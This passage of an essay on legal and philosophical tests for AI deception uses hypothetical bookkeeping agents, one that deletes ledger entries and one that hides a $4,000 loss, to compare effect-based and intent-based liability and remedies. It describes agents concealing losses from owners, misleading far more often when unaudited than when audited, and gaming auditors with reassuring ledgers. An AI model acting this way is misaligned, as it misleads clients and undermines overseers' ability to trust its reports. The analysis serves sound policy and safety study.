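| The plain reporter | Not misleading, because a reasonable reader would understand it. If only the owner's actual belief counted, it would be misleading. | Not concealment | Not liable, unless the firm knew that he regularly misread such reports |

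The firm that uses the tidier may fare worse under the negligence test than the firm that uses the hider, because anyone who reads the clean-up rule can see what will go wrong, while the hider's behaviour may surprise even a careful firm. That is a sensible way to judge the firms, but it doesn't help much in deciding which agent is more dangerous.

A test that considered only what the owner actually believed would do worst. It would clear a system that tried to hide a loss but failed to mislead the owner, and condemn one that told the truth but was misunderstood. Any workable effect-based test therefore has to consider the likely effect on a reasonable reader, as consumer law does.

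In every version, the firm might argue that the owner should have been more careful. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) describes users as active participants in their own deception, though it acknowledges that this may sound harsh. It aims to help users take back some control, not to excuse developers. Schneier notes that in the Munich case about Google's summaries, the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". But Google's summaries were false, while the plain reporter's sentence is true and clear. If the agent had shortened it to "Invoice 118: settled", the misunderstanding would be the report's fault rather than the owner's.

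### Failed attempts and honest mistakes

Critics can object that an effect-based test misses an agent that tries to hide something and fails. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition in which deception is a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a false belief, "whether successful or not". On that definition, a reliable backup that defeats the attempt does not change whether the agent deceived anyone.

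Tarsney can partly answer this, because a statement that tends to mislead is deceptive even if it misleads nobody on one occasion. But if the backup restores every deleted entry, deleting one doesn't tend to mislead anybody. A better reply, which Tarsney does not make, is that an investigator could copy the whole system, switch off the copy's backup and count how often the owner would be misled. This test measures only effects, but it would detect an agent that tried to hide an entry and was thwarted by the backup. It would also detect an agent that deleted entries only to tidy up, and it should, because either agent could cost the owner money if the backup failed.

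Another objection is that honest error and concealment can look the same. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tells graders of AI answers not to count ordinary mistakes as deception, and to count withheld information only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. A grader who had only the bookkeeping agent's log and report should therefore record no deception. An auditor using *ASSERT* could record deception on the same evidence, because the bank statement contradicts the impression that nothing is wrong and the owner would act differently if he knew. Two published "deception rates" for the same agent could differ widely just because the graders used different standards.

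Defenders of an effect-based test can reply that it is useful when nobody can tell error from concealment. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may be agreeing with the user because its training rewarded agreement, or it may be pursuing a goal such as keeping the user engaged. The model's statement and the user's mistake are the same in each case. Shi and colleagues therefore classify outputs as deceptive if they systematically cause or maintain false beliefs, and investigate the explanation afterwards. This approach works well for deciding who should pay for the supplement, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do about the model.

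### Predicting what the agent will do next

Why a system misleads people matters because the remedies differ. According to Shi and colleagues, developers can correct a misleading habit by changing what they reward in training. If the system misleads people in pursuit of an objective, developers may have to restrict the objective or what the system can learn about its situation. The dangers also grow differently, because a habit stays within the kinds of behaviour that training produced, whereas strategic deception is limited only by the system's abilities.

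Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes a related objection to Tarsney. A definition based on behaviour covers many simple cases and doesn't pick out the ones that could cause large-scale harm. Berger would reserve the term "strategic deception" for cases that meet these conditions:

- The system's behaviour gives someone a false belief, or stops them from learning the truth.
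- The system believes the truth.
- The system wants the other person to be wrong, believes that its behaviour will have this result, and behaves that way because of this desire and belief.

A belief or desire here is any internal state that guides behaviour in the right way, so even a thermostat has very limited beliefs and desires. The tidier would not qualify as concealing anything, because no representation of the owner's beliefs guides its deletions. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings can also use the definition to look for a representation of what the other person will think.

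A hypothetical example shows what an effect-based test could miss. Suppose the tidier misleads its clients in 2% of months, whether or not anybody audits the accounts, while the hider misleads them in 0.1% of audited months and 10% of unaudited ones. If the developer audits every month of its trial, the tidier will appear to mislead clients twenty times as often as the hider, even though the hider will mislead them five times as often as the tidier once clients use the agents without audits.

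Tarsney accepts that a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances, and that this could matter for managing risk. But whether it does is, for Tarsney, an empirical question largely separate from philosophical disputes about minds. On this view, a developer should test the agents with and without audits.

The reply is right, but it is a large concession, because a tester who varies whether anyone will look and compares how often the agent misleads is more or less carrying out the functional-intent test. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers who avoid all talk of mental states will find it hard to consider strategic deception. Those researchers may not need the vocabulary, but they do need to compare the agent's behavior across conditions, which they can't do with a single misleading report.

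### Useless disclosure and unfair blame

If a firm can be liable for what its agent leaves out, it may tell the agent to report everything. The owner would then receive a list of all 3,000 steps the agent took in May, with the second payment on page 41. Under an effect-based test, this report would not protect the firm, just as small print does not protect an advertiser, because an owner who has to read 41 pages to discover his loss is still likely to miss it.

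Detailed records are still useful if somebody else reads them. Tarsney proposes "extreme transparency" rules requiring AI-generated content to identify the model that produced it and include the prompt and the full, unedited output, perhaps through a scannable code. Other AI systems would check the content and add context for readers. The accountancy firm could similarly send the complete log to a checking program and give the owner one line about the $4,000. Tarsney acknowledges that such checking only works if the system doing it is accurate.

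*truthfulness standards and credibility* raises a harder problem. Whoever enforces a standard of truthfulness has to judge whether statements are true, so developers have an incentive to make their systems convincing to the judge, which may not make them truthful. If auditors inspect ledgers, for example, training could produce an agent that writes reassuring ledgers. The best defence is to check reports against something the agent can't alter, such as the bank's own records. This works for payments, but bank records can't show whether an agent's advice about expanding the business was misleading.

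The word "deception" can also mislead people. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes that criminal law punishes intentional harm more severely than reckless or negligent harm. It also reports Kneer's account of the ordinary meaning of deception, which includes knowing that a statement is false and intending someone to believe it. If a court announced that a firm's agent had deceived a client, many people would assume that the court had found both knowledge and intent, and the firm could lose customers over an accusation that nobody had proved.

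A court can avoid this by calling the report "misleading", the term European consumer law uses. Tarsney summarises the effect-based definition as "misleadingness", although the paper keeps the word "deceptive". Using the milder word need not weaken the remedy. In a law firm's article, *how to ensure ai tells you the truth*, Oxford researchers accept that AI developers do not intend to undermine democratic debate with false statements. This affects how morally culpable the developers are, but not necessarily their responsibilities.

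### Different tests for different remedies

Gervais and Nay argue that intent serves different purposes in different areas of law, which suggests using different tests for different remedies. One such rule would require only a misleading effect for compensation, but evidence of functional intent for reporting duties, penalties and the withdrawal of a model. Gervais and Nay don't propose this combination, and it suits some of these remedies better than others.

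Judging concealment by its effect alone works well for compensation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Trump administration also favours liability but wants to rely on existing law. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". If a bookkeeping agent hides a $4,000 loss in one of every 10,000 reports, full compensation costs an average of 40 cents a report. The firm can add that to its price far more easily than one client can absorb a $4,000 loss.

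Ayres and Balkin would generally require only reasonable care. For copyright, they propose a safe harbour for AI companies that take reasonable steps to prevent infringement, such as filtering their models' output, even if some infringing material gets through. A safe harbour for concealment would encourage firms to check ledgers against bank statements, but a client harmed despite those checks would bear the loss. For bookkeeping, where the firm chose the agent and can spread the cost, compensation based on effect seems fairer. The safe harbour is better suited to questions about politicians, because a developer that could avoid liability by taking care would have less reason to make its model refuse to answer.

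A serious misleading effect, or a near miss like the thwarted hider's, should be enough to require a report, even without evidence of functional intent. Companies usually find such evidence by investigating an incident, so a company that had to report only after finding it would have a reason not to investigate. The company could add the results of any reruns later. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

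Investigators should not rely on the agent's own explanation. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model has to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later the user asks what the number was. The experimenter can make every run identical until that final answer and allow randomness only there. If the model then answers 7 in one run and 3 in another, it can't have settled on a different number in each run beforehand, because the runs were the same up to that point. Likewise, an agent that explains in June why it deleted an entry in May may be making up the reason as it answers.

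A language model can also produce a single false sentence by chance. It gives each possible next word a score, and software picks a word, often partly at random. Shkolnikov points out that the scores may strongly favour the truth even when the software picks a falsehood. A developer that kept the scores could check whether "paid once" or "paid twice" had scored higher.

Penalties punish companies and people, so they should depend on the intent of the company or person, not the agent's. Evidence about the agent is still relevant, because a firm that learns from reruns that its agent hides losses, and keeps using it, is knowingly exposing its clients to concealment. Because people can go to prison, the liberty argument for requiring a guilty state of mind applies fully. The Hawley and Murphy bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking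 incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). If the criminal part required only a failure to set reasonable limits, prosecutors could charge people who were merely careless. Criminal penalties for concealment by an agent should require at least recklessness, which is the Model Penal Code's default.

Withdrawing a model is meant to prevent future harm, so the decision should depend on what the model is likely to do. Tarsney suggests that regulators could ban models that are especially prone to mislead. A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Evidence of functional intent is a strong reason to withdraw an agent, because the agent may conceal more when people check less, but a regulator shouldn't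 have to wait for such evidence. An agent whose faulty clean-up rule hides real payments from clients in 2% of months should also be out of use until somebody fixes it. Its developer could return it to service by correcting the rule and showing that real payments now stay in the ledger. If an agent showed functional intent to conceal, its developer would also have to show that it behaves the same way when it expects nobody to check.
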